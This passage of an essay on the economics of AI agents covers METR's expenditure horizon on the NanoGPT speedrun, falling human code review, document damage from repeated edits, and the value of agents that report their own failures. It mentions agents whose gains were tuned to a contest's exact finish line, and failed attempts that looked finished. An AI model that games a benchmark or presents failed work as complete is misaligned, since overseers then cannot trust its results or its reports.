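Using a cheaper model is usually a mistake when errors are costly. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) assign a dollar cost to mistakes, delays and unanswered questions. On difficult mathematics problems, models that reason before answering were the better choice once a mistake cost more than one cent, and few mistakes in office work cost that little.

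### The expenditure horizon

A break-even success rate suits tasks that an agent either completes or doesn't. It is less useful for work such as speeding up a program, where more spending can bring more improvement. METR proposed the expenditure horizon for such work in July 2026. This is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person below that budget and less above it.

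METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Since 2024, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. Interviews with two leading contestants, along with an AI model's estimates for all the entries, suggested that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

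Six models then worked on a record from March 2026, with budgets of up to $10,000 each for model use and experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Their apparent gains came from random variation in training times and disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. The two best results depend heavily on how hard the work is for people:

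| Model | Confirmed speed-up | Horizon if people need $1,000 per 1% | If people need $2,500 | If people need $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

Even these speed-ups include changes that the contest would not accept. Its maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas good enough to merge, and those ideas accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rejected changes worked only because they were tuned to the contest's exact finish line.

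The agents mostly adjusted settings, and once they had found the easy gains, further spending on them led to little improvement, so doubling the spending would not necessarily double the gains. People kept finding improvements at about the same cost as before. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) describes a similar pattern across other kinds of work, where agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all.

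So a cheap trial with an agent is often sensible even if a person will have to finish the job. But the study compared agents working alone with people working alone, and a person who uses an agent for the easy gains could do better than either. The study's agent setup was also inefficient, with running experiments accounting for 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. A more efficient setup would save money but probably wouldn't lead to larger improvements.

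### How much code people review and release

Software companies have the best data on what happens when attempts become cheap and checking doesn't. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted AI tools. They matched each one with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Output rose at every stage, but much less at the stages closer to a finished product:

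| Stage | Output after adopting all three generations of AI tools |
|---|---|
| lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| pull requests (changes proposed for a project) | 2.5 times |
| projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. Review time sets a similar limit in the GDPval figures. It takes up 109 of the 404 minutes, so even an instant, perfect model could make the work at most 3.7 times as fast. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but no increase in how much people used new apps. Their study has little direct information on software quality and doesn't cover software that companies build for themselves.

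*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. AI adoption probably explains only part of that rise, about a 1.5-fold increase by the study's main estimate. By then, the company was spending $856 per developer a month on Claude Code, or about $19 per pull request.

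Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The company kept up largely by having people check less:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Perhaps the dropped reviews had rarely caught serious problems, or the AI reviewers caught them instead. He et al. warn that reversals don't capture defects that take time to appear or code that becomes hard to maintain. In terms of the first rule, the company reduced the effort spent on checking without knowing whether the share of missed errors went up.

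Open-source projects also merge a lot of AI-assisted code with little scrutiny. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests written by people with AI help had no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of about 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may come from a few very active accounts. Review comments per line of code have roughly halved since early 2024, including for code written without AI.

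The evidence on how long reviews take is mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merge faster than people's, although requests from four of the five agents drew more comments. In the company study, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first review to merging than others of the same size by the same author. The first result may reflect smaller, better-defined changes, as the paper suggests. Agents therefore don't clearly make each review faster, and the time saved on review comes mainly from reviewing less.

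### Damage that is easy to miss

A missed error can spread when an agent keeps working on the same file. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested this at Microsoft with documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes and sheet music. They asked each model to make an edit and then reverse it. In one case, the model split a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back in date order. A perfect model would restore the original, so the researchers could measure the damage by comparing the result with the original, without writing an answer key.

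After ten such pairs, or 20 edits, even the best models had damaged a good part of the content:

| Model | Content intact after 2 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with at least one severe failure by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55% |

These three models lost an average of 25%, and all 19 models tested lost about half. Over 80% of the damage came from severe failures, meaning pairs of edits that each lost at least ten points. The errors didn't build up evenly, so a user who checks the first few edits can easily be falsely reassured. With GPT-5.4, 86% of runs had no severe failure in the first pair of edits, but more than half had one by the end.

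Automatic checking is difficult too. General methods, including an AI judge, measured the damage poorly, so Laban and colleagues wrote a separate program for each field to compare the content of two documents. The stronger models tended to alter content rather than delete it, and a changed amount in a ledger is harder to spot than a missing page.

The 25% comes from what Microsoft's follow-up note, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes as a stress test that doesn't measure task success, so it is not a failure rate for office tasks. The note adds that commercial products can reduce the damage with checks between steps. Results also varied by field, and 17 of the 19 models preserved Python code almost perfectly. Four of the models did slightly worse when given tools for editing files, but the tools were basic. *DocOps* (2026) tested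 agents in complete harnesses and still found that performance fell substantially as editing tasks required them to track more steps and preserve more of a document's structure.

The models in the Microsoft study date from March 2026 or earlier, and progress has been fast. GPT-4o, from 2024, kept only 14.7% of the content intact. Newer models may do much better, but someone handing over a ledger for repeated edits should still keep the original and compare totals after each step. This takes little effort and would catch many changed amounts.

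### Knowing which attempts failed

An agent that reliably reports its own failures can be cheaper than a more accurate one that doesn't. Suppose one agent succeeds 90% of the time, but the finance director has to check every ledger, so the average cost is $35. Another succeeds only 80% of the time but always reports its failures, so nobody needs to check the other ledgers. Its average cost is $25, which is $5 for the attempt plus a 20% chance of paying a person $100.

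The warnings have to be very good, though. If the second agent reports nine in ten of its failures and raises a false alarm on one in ten of its successes, and the finance director checks only the ledgers it flags, 2% of ledgers will have unreported errors. At $1,000 per error, these cost an average of $20 per ledger, and the total rises to about $48. To match the more accurate agent's cost at this false-alarm rate, the second agent can miss only about one failure in 40. Current agents often fall far short of this, since two thirds of the failed Thinkingbox attempts looked finished.

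Knowing in advance which tasks an agent can do also lowers the cost. If an agent always succeeds on the same half of the tasks, and the company knows which half, it can hand those over unchecked and give the rest to a person, for an average cost of $52.50 per task. If the company doesn't know and checks everything, the average is $75. The agent would need a success rate of 72.5% to bring that down to $52.50.

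An agent can also use its confidence to decide when to stop. If nobody will check the ledger and an error costs $1,000, paying a person $100 to do the task is cheaper whenever the agent's chance of success is below 90%. This works only if the agent's confidence is lower on the ledgers it gets wrong.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Suppose a person and an agent each get 95% of ledgers right. The person's mistakes are mostly mistyped amounts and cost $100 each to correct. The agent's mistakes are more severe, such as overwriting another month's records, and cost $5,000 each. If nobody checks the work, mistakes add an average of $5 to the cost of each ledger the person does and $250 to each one the agent does. The agent saves $95 on the work but adds $245 in mistakes, so replacing the person at equal accuracy would raise the average cost of a ledger by $150.

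The agent may also make the same mistake in many places at once. If every department uses the same agent and it picks the old travel policy, all their ledgers could have the wrong hotel limit in the same month. Different clerks are less likely to all make the same mistake at the same time, and one may notice that a colleague's figures look odd.

Two workers who check each other catch more errors if they make different mistakes. Suppose a person and an agent each do the same ledgers and get 90% right, and their failures are independent. Both will be wrong on only 1% of ledgers. On another 18%, exactly one will be wrong, and the disagreement shows that someone should look again. If a second copy of the agent replaces the person and fails on the same ledgers in the same way, both copies will give the same wrong answer on 10% of ledgers. Undetected failures could therefore rise tenfold, even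 though the second copy is as accurate as the person.

Real workers and agents fall somewhere between these cases, because some ledgers are hard for everyone. Their average success rates don't show how much their failures overlap, but a company can measure this by giving its staff and the agent the same sample of ledgers and comparing which ones each gets wrong.
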